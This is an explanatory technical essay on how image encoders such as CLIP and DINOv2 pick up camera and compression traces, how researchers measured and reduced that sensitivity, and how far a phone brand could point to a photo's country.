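The study gives a 50% baseline for the corresponding probe but none for the neighbour test. If a share p of the pictures in the test collection came from smartphones, unrelated neighbours would match the query with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when smartphone and other pictures are equally common. The lowest figure in the table is 52.4%, and an encoder is unlikely to do worse than chance, so the baseline is probably no higher than that, which would put p between about 39% and 61%.

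In CLIP, about seven of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera, instead of the expected five. For DINOv2, the excess is less than half a picture. CLIP stands out even among caption-trained encoders. SigLIP, for example, scores less than one percentage point above MoCo v3, which was trained on images alone.

The researchers used no mask here, so some of CLIP's excess may come from differences in what people photograph with phones. They also don't mention excluding other pictures by the same photographer, who probably used the same camera. But these problems affect every encoder in the table, and DINOv2 still shows almost no grouping by camera type. If subject matter were the main reason for the 70%, DINOv2 would probably show more grouping, since it is good at recognising objects.

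### When processing changes the category

Ramos and colleagues next tested whether the traces could change how a picture was classified. They classified each test picture by a vote among its nearest training pictures, using ten neighbours for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist. The task was to name the object or species, so an ideal encoder would ignore the file's compression.

Suppose the test picture shows a fox and has JPEG quality 75. In the matched condition, the training foxes also have quality 75 and all other training pictures have quality 95. In the mismatched condition, the training foxes have quality 95 and all other training pictures have quality 75. In the baseline, every picture has the same quality.

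For sensitive encoders, the matched condition raised accuracy and the mismatched one lowered it. JPEG compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made little difference. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive and image-only encoders the least. In one example from a caption-trained ConvNeXt, Ramos and colleagues show that 4 of the 10 nearest neighbours belonged to the right category at baseline, 8 with matched compression, and 2 with mismatched compression. They chose this example from one of the most affected encoders, so it doesn't show the typical size of the effect.

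Two milder conditions had much less effect, with accuracy typically only slightly below the baseline. In one, all the training pictures shared a setting that differed from the test picture's. In the other, the researchers assigned settings to the training pictures at random. The small effect makes sense because a mismatch that affects every candidate equally shouldn't change their order much, and random mismatches favour no category.

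The large effects therefore depended on an artificial setup in which the researchers built a separate training set for each test picture, using its correct answer. Real collections are rarely so extreme, but a weaker version of the pattern would arise in geolocation wherever the mix of phones differs between countries.

### One retrieval worked through

The cleanest evidence about cameras comes from PairCams, a set of 730 pairs of photos that the researchers took themselves. For each pair, they photographed the same object or scene from the same angle with a smartphone and an older digital camera, using no flash and leaving white balance and exposure on automatic.

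The task is to use one picture of a pair as the query to find the other among distractors, which are pictures of different scenes. Both cameras photographed every scene, so the researchers could use the same distractor scenes twice, once with pictures from each type of camera.

In an example with invented numbers, the query is a phone picture of a red bicycle against a wall, and the target is a picture of the same bicycle taken with an old Canon. The distractor most likely to be mistaken for the target is a picture of a different red bicycle. Judged by content alone, the query's similarity is 0.90 to the target and 0.86 to the distractor. Sharing a camera type adds 0.06.

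- If the distractors come from older cameras, neither picture gets the bonus. The target wins by 0.90 to 0.86.
- If the distractors come from phones, the other bicycle gets the bonus and reaches 0.92. The target stays at 0.90 and comes second.

The search now returns the wrong bicycle, even though neither scene has changed. The camera matters only when two candidates already have similar scores. A picture of a fountain with a similarity of 0.50 would still rank far below the top, even with the bonus.

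In the experiment, all the encoders did better when the query and the distractors came from different types of camera. Caption-trained encoders had the largest gaps between the two conditions. One that found the target almost every time in the easier condition could score below 0.85 when the distractors shared the query's camera type. Ramos and colleagues write that encoders "consistently fail" in this harder condition, which is too strong, since a score near 0.85 still means success in about five searches out of six. The experiment is nevertheless direct evidence that changing only the camera used for the distractors can change a system's output.

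The experiment compares old cameras with new ones as much as it compares phones with conventional cameras. Nearly all the phones date from 2018 to 2023, and the conventional cameras date from 2004 to 2014. Noise, colour and automatic processing all changed considerably over those years. The difference between two current phones might affect the search much less.

The researchers state that every phone in PairCams dates from 2018 or later, but their camera list includes ten pictures from a 2013 Motorola Moto G. The list also adds up to 740 smartphone pictures and 720 others, although each pair should contribute one of each. The totals would be 730 each if the Moto G served as the older camera in ten pairs. Those pairs would then compare two phones of different ages.

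A few devices also dominate the collection. The iPhone XR took about 40% of the pictures on the newer side, and one Canon compact took about 39% on the older side. A different selection of cameras could change the size of the gap.

### Information that is present but not used

The image-only encoders show that a probe can recover camera information from an embedding even when that information has little influence on which pictures lie close together. After the correction to the masking, these encoders hold a good deal of information about the camera, and more than any other encoders on some properties, yet they remain among the least affected in the PairCams search.

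A geolocation system that trains a classifier on the embedding adds another step. As a simplification, suppose an embedding is the sum of a scene part s and a camera part c. A linear classifier gives each country a score by multiplying the embedding by that country's weights, w:

w · (s + c) = w · s + w · c

If w · c is the same for every country, the camera cannot affect which country the classifier picks. A successful probe for the camera's maker shows that some weights make the camera part matter, but not that training on countries would find such weights. A plain similarity search, as in PairCams, has no trained weights that could cancel the camera part. A classifier could learn to ignore that part, or to rely on it more than the search does if phones are correlated with countries in the training data.

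None of these experiments involved predicting a location. They support the first two links between camera and country, that the camera's trace survives in the pixels and that it survives in the embedding. The retrieval test also partly supports the fourth link, that the model's answer depends on the trace.

Later measurements agree with these results, though they come from five of the same six researchers and reuse both collections. Stojnić and colleagues report that a ResNet50, an older network design, trained on ImageNet-1k labels named the maker with 23.8% accuracy. Its PairCams score changed by 3.5 percentage points depending on the type of camera behind the distractors, much less than the scores of the most sensitive caption-trained encoders. They say it is an open question how strongly this sensitivity affects other tasks. No independent group appears to have replicated the results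 yet. PairCams is public, but Ramos and colleagues described FlickrExif as still private on their project page, so another group might have to build its own collection to repeat the test on camera makers.

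## Why encoders learn camera traces, and what reduces them

Ramos and colleagues showed that encoders hold camera and processing traces, but the researchers could not identify the cause. Their 2026 follow-up proposes that encoders learn these traces because they correlate with what pictures show. Football photographers, for example, tend to use long lenses. An encoder learning to match football pictures with their captions can lower its error slightly by detecting signs of a long lens, so training favours keeping those signs in the embedding. Stojnić and colleagues add that networks tend to rely on simple signals, and a pattern in the pixels is much simpler than the concept of a football match.

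If this is right, a stronger correlation in the training data should make the encoder more sensitive. Besides using probes, the researchers measured sensitivity in two ways, both built on the 2025 experiments. The processing gap is the difference in accuracy between the matched condition, where the correct category shares the test picture's processing, and the mismatched one. The camera gap is the change in PairCams accuracy when the distractors come from the query's type of camera instead of the other type. A gap of zero would mean the trace had no overall effect on accuracy.

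### How closely compression follows the subject

The researchers first measured how strongly JPEG settings correlate with categories in ImageNet. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when two properties are unrelated, to 1, when they go together as closely as possible. The calculation starts with the number of pictures in each combination of category and setting, and compares it with the number to expect if the two were unrelated:

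χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of pictures, and m is the number of categories or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of foxes and 100 of teapots. Sixty of the fox pictures and 40 of the teapot pictures have JPEG quality 75, and the rest have quality 95. If quality and subject were unrelated, each of the four groups would contain 50 pictures. Each group's actual count differs from 50 by 10, so χ² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8, and V is √(8/200) = 0.2.

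Stojnić and colleagues found a V of 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. These correlations are weak. In the example, a V of 0.047 would mean that about 52 foxes and 48 teapots had quality 75. Part of the correlation may be chance, because V is rarely exactly zero even when two properties are unrelated. With so many categories, chance alone would give about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. If the published values include this chance effect, removing it would leave roughly 0.04 and 0.05, and ImageNet-21k would still have the stronger correlation.

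The researchers then compared existing encoders of four designs, each with one version trained on each collection. The ImageNet-21k versions consistently held more information about processing and cameras and had larger gaps. This fits the hypothesis, but ImageNet-21k also has about ten times as many pictures and more than twenty times as many categories, and the training recipes differed slightly. Any of these differences could affect what an encoder retains.

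### Giving each category its own compression

The researchers created the correlation themselves to isolate its effect. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels, from 75 to 95, with colour stored at either full or reduced resolution. They randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k categories, so about 45 categories shared each setting. They then recompressed every picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a randomly chosen setting otherwise. The setting is therefore unrelated to the category at p = 0 and fully determined by it at p = 100%.

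In this design V is roughly equal to p, so the natural correlation in ImageNet-1k, where V is 0.047, corresponds to a p of about 5%. Even that could help a network a little, because a picture with a given compression setting would have about a 9% chance of belonging to one of the 45 categories assigned to that setting, compared with 4.5% if compression and subject were unrelated.

The researchers trained a ResNet50 from scratch on each version of the data. Probes identified the JPEG setting at near chance when p = 0 and more accurately as p increased, and the gaps widened. Object recognition accuracy on ordinary test pictures barely changed while the correlation was weak, but fell more and more as it strengthened. However, accuracy rose with p on test pictures recompressed by the same rule as the training pictures.

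The matched test made the networks that depended most on compression look best. A geolocation benchmark could have the same problem if its test and training pictures came from the same collection, because any correlation between phones and countries would be present in both.

The researchers changed only the compression, but sensitivity to other traces also increased with p. Probes became better at identifying resizing, the camera's maker and the aperture, and tests on the remaining properties showed the same pattern. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to use fine pixel patterns in general. An encoder could therefore become sensitive to whether a photo was taken with a phone partly because compression correlated with subjects in its training data, even if phone use did not.

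The trends also appeared in two transformer networks, which have a different design from ResNet50, and when the researchers varied the pictures' size instead of their compression, using 13 sizes from a quarter to four times the original area.

A probe identified the JPEG setting less accurately with the network trained at p = 0 than with one trained on the original ImageNet. The researchers take this as confirmation that the original pictures contain a correlation, but random recompression could also explain the difference, either by obscuring the original compression traces or by training the network to ignore them. Comparing different values of p avoids this problem because all those training sets were recompressed.

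In another variant, a fraction of the categories always followed their assigned settings, while pictures in the other categories received random ones. This seemed to increase sensitivity more than having the same fraction of pictures in every category follow their assigned settings. The researchers suggest that a correlation has more effect when it covers whole categories. However, covering whole categories also makes the correlation stronger, which may explain the greater sensitivity. V is √0.2, or about 0.45, when 20% of categories always follow their settings, but 0.2 when 20% of the pictures in every category do.

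### Where a network discards the trace

ResNet50 processes a picture in five blocks, and the researchers trained a probe on the output of each. In every network they tested, the probe could identify the compression well after two blocks and better after three. The probe's accuracy then declined in the network trained on the original ImageNet, but it kept improving through the last block when the training data contained a strong artificial correlation.

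A network's early blocks detect edges and other small patterns, so they are likely to pick up traces of compression whether or not these are useful. The correlation between compression and subject seems to determine whether the later blocks discard those traces. Information about resizing also persisted in the network trained with correlated compression, although its training data had no strong correlation between size and subject.

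Embeddings usually come from the end of a network. A system that uses features from the middle could therefore get more information about processing, and perhaps about the camera, than tests of the final embedding suggest.

### Camera settings and captions

Compression is easy to manipulate, but the hypothesis also covers cameras and should apply to encoders trained on captions. To test this, the researchers used the roughly 40 million Re-LAION-2B pictures that still had EXIF fields. Captions have no fixed categories, so the researchers grouped those with similar meanings using a topic-modelling program and assigned each picture to one of 6,238 topics.

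People had photographed the topics with different camera settings. Football pictures had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

For every picture, the researchers combined the camera maker, aperture, exposure time and ISO into one label. They then selected three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each:

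- The baseline set was a random sample, in which the V between topic and camera label was 0.255.
- For the stronger correlation, they took pictures only from the 40 most frequent topics for each camera label, which raised V to 0.396.
- For the weaker correlation, they reduced every topic to the size of the rarest one within each camera label, which lowered V to 0.166.

They trained a ResNet50 on each set to match pictures with captions, using CLIP's objective. The stronger correlation consistently produced larger gaps, and the weaker one usually produced smaller gaps. Networks trained on the set with the weaker correlation also recognised ordinary ImageNet objects best, while those trained on the set with the stronger correlation did worst. Two other network designs gave consistent results.

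The probe results were less conclusive. Stojnić and colleagues reasonably argue that the gaps matter more, because they show whether a trace interferes with recognising the subject. But under the hypothesis, a stronger correlation should also have made the camera easier to identify from the embedding, and the experiment gives only uncertain support for that.

It is also unclear which part of the camera label had the effect. Exposure time and ISO depend heavily on the light, and aperture changes how blurred the background looks, so these settings can correlate strongly with topics even if camera makers do not. The maker is probably the most relevant part for geolocation, but the experiment doesn't measure its effect separately.

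The V of 0.255 isn't directly comparable with ImageNet's 0.047, because the two calculations use different numbers of categories and settings. The training sets were also small for this kind of encoder, each containing about 0.3% of Re-LAION-2B, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-scale model.

### Traces in generated pictures

Stojnić and colleagues expected an encoder trained on generated pictures to hold fewer traces, because such pictures are made without a lens or sensor and can all be compressed the same way. They trained networks on pictures of the ImageNet categories made by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and saved at a single high-quality JPEG setting.

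A probe could still identify the JPEG setting with 29.9% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing, and the amount of resizing with 61.6% accuracy, against 33.3%. For a ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet, the probe's accuracy was 37.3% and 63.4%, respectively. The resizing gap was larger with generated pictures, at 6.1 percentage points compared with 4.2.

The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion learned to reproduce traces from its training photographs, including how those traces correlate with the subject. If football pictures tend to show the effects of a long lens, generated football pictures may too. But a network might also retain some information about compression and size even when neither correlates with the subject, because nothing in training removes it. Randomly recompressing the generated pictures before training would help separate these explanations.

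Sensitivity to traces can help detect generated pictures. The researchers classified each test picture as real or generated by copying the label of the known picture with the closest embedding. A network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, only slightly better than chance. Networks trained with p = 50% and p = 100% did noticeably better. Sensitivity to traces may partly explain why earlier studies found CLIP embeddings effective for the same task.

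### Colour fringes in a network trained without labels

A network can learn a camera trace without labels. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network on ImageNet pictures without using their category labels. The network received two square patches from the same picture and had to predict which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. The researchers hoped this would force it to learn about objects. For instance, a network that recognises a cat's ear and mouth can infer that the ear belongs above the mouth.

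The researchers tried to block easy ways of predicting how two patches were arranged. They left a gap of about half a patch so that the network couldn't simply match edges, and shifted patches randomly by up to 7 pixels to make long lines less useful. But in early tests, patches with unrelated content sometimes had similar embeddings because they came from the same part of the frame. The researchers traced this to the coloured fringes that lenses leave along edges. In some cameras, the lens shrinks the green part of the image slightly toward the centre relative to red and blue. The direction and width of the fringe then show where a patch lay in the frame, and the network can infer the arrangement from two such positions without recognising anything in the patches.

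To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the position of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but on the 10% of pictures where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they suppressed the fringes, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321. Choosing the best pictures makes the improvement over guessing look larger, but this applies to both networks, so the rise in error is better evidence that the fringes helped than the comparison with guessing. The remaining improvement over guessing could come from that selection, from fringes that survived, or from scene content such as sky, which is usually near the top.

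The researchers suppressed the fringes by removing differences along the axis from green to magenta. For a pixel with red, green and blue values R, G and B, the formula is:

d = (2G − R − B) / 6

new pixel = (R + d, G − 2d, B + d)

This makes green equal to the average of red and blue. A grass-green pixel of (60, 120, 40) becomes about (83, 73, 63), a dull brown, so the method can also remove real information about the scene. An alternative method replaced two of each patch's three colour channels with faint noise. The network then had only one colour channel and could not measure the separation between colours. The two methods performed similarly.

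Later work on learning from patches found the same shortcut. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) used chroma blurring, which spreads out the colours near an edge until the colour fringe blends into its surroundings. It also noted that the fringes vary between lenses, which makes them an unreliable guide to a patch's position but could make them useful for identifying a camera. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) trained a second network to alter pictures to remove shortcuts. When the task was to predict patches' relative positions, the most prominent feature this network changed was colour fringes at high-contrast edges.

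The fringes in these experiments revealed position within the frame, not the camera or the country. But the experiments show that a network can learn to detect a faint lens trace on its own when the trace makes its training task easier.

### Why image-only encoders are less sensitive

DINO-family encoders such as DINOv2 also train on images alone, but by matching altered views of the same picture. According to Stojnić and colleagues, they are less sensitive to traces because they train without labels or captions, so the network can't directly lower its error by using a correlation between cameras and subjects. Traces can still help it match two views that share them.

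DINOv2's training also includes alterations that can weaken such traces: random blurring, conversion to greyscale, and colour jitter, which randomly changes properties such as brightness, contrast and saturation.

Adding the alterations to caption training can help distinguish these explanations. If the alterations cause the low sensitivity, they should reduce a caption encoder's sensitivity too. Ramos and colleagues trained a caption encoder with and without DINOv2-style colour changes and blur, both from scratch and starting from an encoder already trained on LAION pictures. The alterations greatly reduced how well a probe could predict an image's processing. Its ability to predict the camera also tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently.

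So the alterations explain at least part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. SigLIP retains less information about JPEG compression than some other caption-trained encoders, although its training doesn't use heavy alterations either. The experiment also doesn't show how much the absence of labels matters on its own.

Camera traces may have fallen less because some of them survive all three alterations. Blur removes fine detail, and jitter shifts colour or brightness across the whole picture, but both largely preserve the difference in brightness between the corners and the centre, as does greyscale conversion. Neither study tested lens traces separately, so this is only a possible explanation.

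### Changing the pictures during training

Stojnić and colleagues tested similar alterations on a ResNet50 trained with ImageNet labels. Its standard training already included RandAugment, which makes random changes to each training picture. Removing any one type of change usually increased sensitivity to traces. Adding blur noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur, colour jitter and greyscale substantially reduced both.

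The table gives the results for this combination, for the linear layer described below, and for the two together. The first four rows are probe accuracies, and the gaps are in percentage points:

| Measure | Guessing | No remedy | Altered pictures | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
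| Camera maker | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Aperture | 5.9% | 11.9% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| JPEG gap | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Resizing gap | – | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Camera gap | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Altering the pictures cut the camera gap by more than half, but the probe's accuracy at identifying the camera's maker fell only from 23.8% to 21.4%. The network still encoded much of this information, but its similarity searches depended on it less. Even with both remedies, the probe's accuracy was nearly eight percentage points above chance.

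ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, by 0.9 points with altered pictures and by 1.7 points with both remedies. The camera gap was measured on the small PairCams collection, so the difference between 1.6 and 2.3 points may not be meaningful.

### Removing traces from a finished encoder

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, so the researchers also developed a method that leaves the encoder unchanged. It adds a linear layer, which turns each embedding into a new one of the same length by taking weighted sums of its numbers. Training alternates between two steps:

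1. A classifier learns to identify a picture's JPEG setting from the new embedding, while the layer stays fixed.
2. The layer changes to make the classifier fail, while the classifier stays fixed.

The second step has three goals: keep each new embedding close to the original, push apart embeddings of pictures with the same setting, and make the classifier's probabilities as close to equal as possible. The researchers repeated the two steps ten times. They got the labels by recompressing ImageNet images, so they didn't need pictures from known cameras.

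Even a newly trained linear probe recovered the camera trace less accurately from the new embeddings than from the original ones. A new linear probe could, in principle, reverse any linear change that preserved all the information, so the layer must have removed some of the trace or made it too weak for the probe to use well.

The method also reduced sensitivity to traces it had not targeted. In the ResNet50 test, training the layer on JPEG settings alone lowered accuracy in identifying the camera's maker from 23.8% to 19.4%, a larger drop than the altered pictures produced. The method led to similar reductions in CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, among other encoders. Accuracy in recognizing ImageNet objects stayed the same or improved slightly in these encoders, but fell by a point in the ResNet50.

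An earlier study of visible shortcuts found that suppressing one could increase reliance on others. Stojnić and colleagues found that suppressing one camera or processing trace instead reduced reliance on others. This is consistent with their finding that making compression predictive also increased sensitivity to the camera. The traces may share some features in the embedding, although neither experiment identifies those features directly.

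### Results on unfamiliar kinds of picture

An encoder that relies less on traces may perform better on pictures whose traces differ from those in its training data. The researchers tested this with three standard variations on ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

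Altering the training pictures raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C, from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. The gain on ImageNet-Sketch may not mean that the network stopped using camera traces, because training partly on grey pictures should help it with colourless drawings anyway. The small gain on ImageNet-C is just as ambiguous, because some of the image corruptions in that test resemble the blur used in training.

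The linear layer provides a better test for drawings and renditions, because it was trained only on recompressed photographs. It improved accuracy in many cases, sometimes considerably. The encoders that had been most sensitive to traces, those trained on captions and the label-trained ConvNeXt, gained the most. The layer sometimes made less sensitive encoders worse, including DINOv2. This pattern supports the idea that traces had interfered with recognition in the sensitive encoders, but developers can't assume the layer will help every model.

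### From objects to countries

The categories in these experiments were objects and caption topics, not places, so applying the results to countries is an inference. The inference is plausible because a label such as "Mexico" affects training the same way as a label such as "fox". An encoder may already have learned to detect a phone's traces before anyone trains it to predict places, for instance because cameras correlated with subjects in its earlier training data.

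The effect could be much larger or smaller, because cameras may correlate with countries more or less strongly than with subjects. A direct experiment could assign a JPEG setting to each country, train a geolocation network at several values of p, and recompress test photographs with another country's setting. If the network's guesses moved toward that country, the compression would have caused the change.

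The remedies may also harm geolocation more than object recognition. A fox can be recognised in greyscale, but red soil or the colour of a road marking can be a legitimate clue to a country. Colour jitter and greyscale would make such clues less reliable, along with the camera's colours. A layer trained to remove compression traces might preserve more of those colour clues, but none of these tests measured its effect on location guesses.

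## How far a camera can point to a country

Even a model that recognised every phone perfectly could use this to infer a country only if phones differ between countries. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the phone provides:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one country divided by the probability of another, before considering the camera. The likelihood ratio is the share of pictures from the first country that contain the camera clue, divided by the share from the second that contain it. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after considering the camera.

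In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B are equally likely, so the prior odds are 1. One phone brand accounts for 60% of the photographs from A and 15% of those from B. If a model recognises that brand in a photograph without error, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.15 = 4. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 80%.

A real model would make mistakes. Suppose it detects the brand in 70% of the pictures that come from it, and also in 20% of the pictures that don't. It then reports the brand for this share of each country's pictures:

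A: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.50

B: 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.275

The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.8, and the probability of A falls to about 65%. False alarms cause much of this drop because they make up more than half of the detections in B.

The prior odds can easily outweigh a clue of this size. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) reports that searching Flickr by country name returned 129,518 geotagged photographs for Switzerland but only 7,303 for Sierra Leone, which has a similar population. A network trained on such a collection would start with odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of Switzerland. If these were the only two candidates, a camera clue that favoured Sierra Leone by a factor of 4 would raise its probability to only 18%.

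### Phone brands in real countries

Real differences between countries range from huge to negligible. Counterpoint Research's *Q2 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives Apple 54% and Samsung 30% of smartphone shipments in the United States in the second quarter of 2026. For India in the same quarter, Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives Apple 8% and Samsung 16%. *A Tale of Three Location Trackers*, a study of devices such as Apple's AirTag, lists shares for more countries from StatCounter, a company that estimates them from web traffic. The table treats each share as the brand's share of photographs, and assumes that the two countries are equally likely and that the model always recognises the brand:

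| Countries | Brand | Share in each | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the first country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, India | Apple | 54%, 8% | 6.8 | 87% |
| United States, India | Samsung | 30%, 16% | 1.9 | 65% |
| United Kingdom, India | Apple | 52.5%, 4.0% | 13 | 93% |
| South Korea, China | Samsung | 68.7%, 1.4% | 49 | 98% |
| France, Italy | Apple | 32.8%, 31.5% | 1.04 | 51% |

The first two rows use Counterpoint's shipment figures, and the others use the web-traffic shares in *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025). Shipments count new phones, while web traffic reflects phones in use, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

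Identifying a country is also harder when there are more than two candidates. If 19 of the StatCounter countries are treated as equally likely, each starts with a probability of 5.3%. Recognising an iPhone raises the probability of the United Kingdom, the most favoured country, to only 10.9%, because iPhones are also common in Hong Kong, Austria, Germany and several others. A brand can therefore rule out some countries fairly well without identifying the right one.

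Imperfect recognition reduces these numbers considerably. Ramos and colleagues found that probes named the right maker for roughly 20% to 30% of masked pictures. Suppose a probe identified 30% of each maker's pictures correctly and spread its errors evenly over the eight wrong answers. It would name Apple for 30% of Apple pictures and about 9% of pictures from other makers. An "Apple" result would then favour the United States over India by a factor of 1.9 instead of 6.8.

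That result would also be rare. Guessing the United States whenever the probe predicted Apple, and India otherwise, would be right 55% of the time, compared with 73% if the probe made no mistakes and 50% by chance. A network that saw the whole picture might recognise phones better than the probe does. It could also use how likely each maker is, instead of only the most likely one.

### Global brands and changing markets

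The same companies sell phones almost everywhere. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) reports that Apple or Samsung was the leading vendor in 12 of 15 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Xiaomi led in Russia, Huawei in China and vivo in India. But a brand that leads in two countries can still help distinguish them if its share is much larger in one.

Brands with a narrower market can give stronger evidence. Vivo had 21% of Indian shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, while in the United States all brands outside the top four had about 3% combined. A vivo phone would therefore favour India over the United States by a factor of at least 7. Recognising the exact model doesn't always help as much. The iPhone 16 was the most-shipped phone in India in the last quarter of 2025, even though Apple had only 12% of the market.

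The ratios also change over time. Apple's share of Indian shipments rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2024 to 12% in the last quarter of 2025, then fell to 8% two quarters later. Counterpoint Research put Apple's share in the United States at 52%, 67% and 54% in the same three quarters. The likelihood ratio of an iPhone photo coming from the United States rather than India would have fallen from 13 to 5.6, then risen to 6.8. The mix of phones in use changes more slowly than shipments because people keep their phones for years. Even so, a model trained on old photographs may learn a ratio that no longer holds.

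### Visitors and wealth

Travellers bring their own phones, so photographs taken in a country may not come from the cameras its residents own. Naggita and colleagues sampled 2,000 photographs from each of eight countries and compared where each was taken with the location on the photographer's Flickr profile. Their figures imply that foreigners took about 73% of the pictures from Sierra Leone and 81% of those from Djibouti, but only 41% of those from Switzerland and 34% of those from Finland. Profile locations can be wrong or out of date, and most of the sampled African pictures date from 2004 to 2012, but the gap between the two pairs of countries is large.

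Visitors' pictures can weaken the signal from the invented brand, which accounts for 60% of residents' pictures in A and 15% in B. Suppose half of all visitors' pictures in both countries come from that brand, and visitors take 73% of the pictures in A and 41% of those in B, as in Sierra Leone and Switzerland. The brand's overall shares become 53% and 29%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.8.

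Visitors' cameras can also become a clue to the country. If most visitors use expensive cameras and residents use cheap phones, a network trained on visitors' pictures may learn to associate the country with expensive cameras. It would then have more trouble placing residents' pictures.

The type of phone people use also correlates with wealth, which can differ as much within a country as between countries. *Facebook Ads as a Demographic Tool to Measure the Urban-Rural Divide* (2020) compared income per person in Italian municipalities with the share of Facebook users who had iPhones or other iOS devices. The correlation was 0.57 in rural municipalities, 0.62 in suburban ones and 0.78 in urban ones. For Android, it was negative in all three, reaching −0.86 in urban municipalities. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of ways to estimate local wealth, describes a similar association between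 iOS and higher socioeconomic status in Atlanta, Santiago and Bogotá.

This makes it risky to multiply the evidence from the phone by the evidence from the scene. If a picture already shows an expensive street, an iPhone is less surprising in any country. As an invented example, suppose iPhones took 70% of pictures in wealthy American districts and 40% in wealthy Indian ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.75, far below the 6.8 from national shipments. Subject matter can cause the same problem when people choose different cameras for different subjects.

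Within one country, the phone model may be more informative than the brand. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) used a mobile operator's records and found nearly the same brand shares in the capital as in the rest of the country, but fewer premium iPhones and more old iPhones and entry-level Samsung phones outside the capital. A geolocation model would have to distinguish phones of the same brand to benefit from this, and Ramos and colleagues' probes did poorly at telling iPhones apart.

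### The cameras behind web photographs

Market shares are a poor substitute for counts of actual training pictures. The largest recent collection of phone photographs is *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026), built to test whether detectors of AI-generated images mistake real phone pictures for fakes. Von Stryk and Keuper started with Re-LAION-5B, a web collection of about 5.5 billion captioned images, and kept large pictures whose EXIF fields named one of 36 phone makers. Removing duplicates, screenshots, drawings and other unsuitable files left 935,399 photographs.

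Apple phones took 68.0% of these pictures, Samsung phones 22.5%, Huawei phones 6.1% and Xiaomi phones 2.6%. Apple's share is slightly higher than its record 67% of shipments in the United States, and far above its share in most countries. The twelve most common models are all iPhones. The phones are also old: the most common is the iPhone 6, and of the 675,816 pictures whose phone had a known release date, only 212 came from phones released in 2021 or later. A geolocation network trained on similar pictures would have almost no chance to learn where people use current phones.

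The researchers also sampled pictures to balance the manufacturers, so even these shares don't show the original mix on the web. Such sampling can distort a likelihood ratio. Suppose a collection contains only Apple and Samsung pictures, with Apple at 60% in A and 20% in B. An iPhone picture then favours A by a factor of 3. If the researchers discard half of the Apple pictures in both places, Apple's shares fall to 43% and 11%, and the factor rises to 3.9.

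The ratio of Apple to Samsung pictures is still six times as high in A as in B after the sampling. Anyone using a balanced collection to measure how phones differ between countries should therefore compare ratios between brands, provided the sampling treated each country the same way.

Valid GPS positions exist for 386,184 of the photographs (41.3%), and 94.2% of the positions are in the northern hemisphere. Von Stryk and Keuper map the pictures by manufacturer but don't publish counts of makers by country. They write that Apple and Samsung dominate every populated region, and that brand and geography are therefore entangled. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because both brands could dominate every region even if their shares varied little between regions.

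Older data would allow a more direct test. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes a Flickr collection that records the cameras used and includes 48,366,323 photographs with a geographic position. A researcher could train a classifier to predict the country from the camera's maker and model alone, then test it on photographers who were not in the training set. Its improvement over always guessing the most common country would show how much perfect recognition of the camera model could add on its own. The result would apply to Flickr users of that period, many of whom used conventional cameras, so it would be weak evidence about phones today.

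### Ten photographs from one phone

Ten pictures from one phone provide no more evidence about the country from its brand than one picture does. For the brand with a likelihood ratio of 4, the first picture would establish the brand, so the ratio would stay at 4 and the probability of A at 80% after all ten. If ten unrelated people each supplied a picture from the same unknown country, and all ten used that brand, the combined ratio would be 4¹⁰, or about a million.

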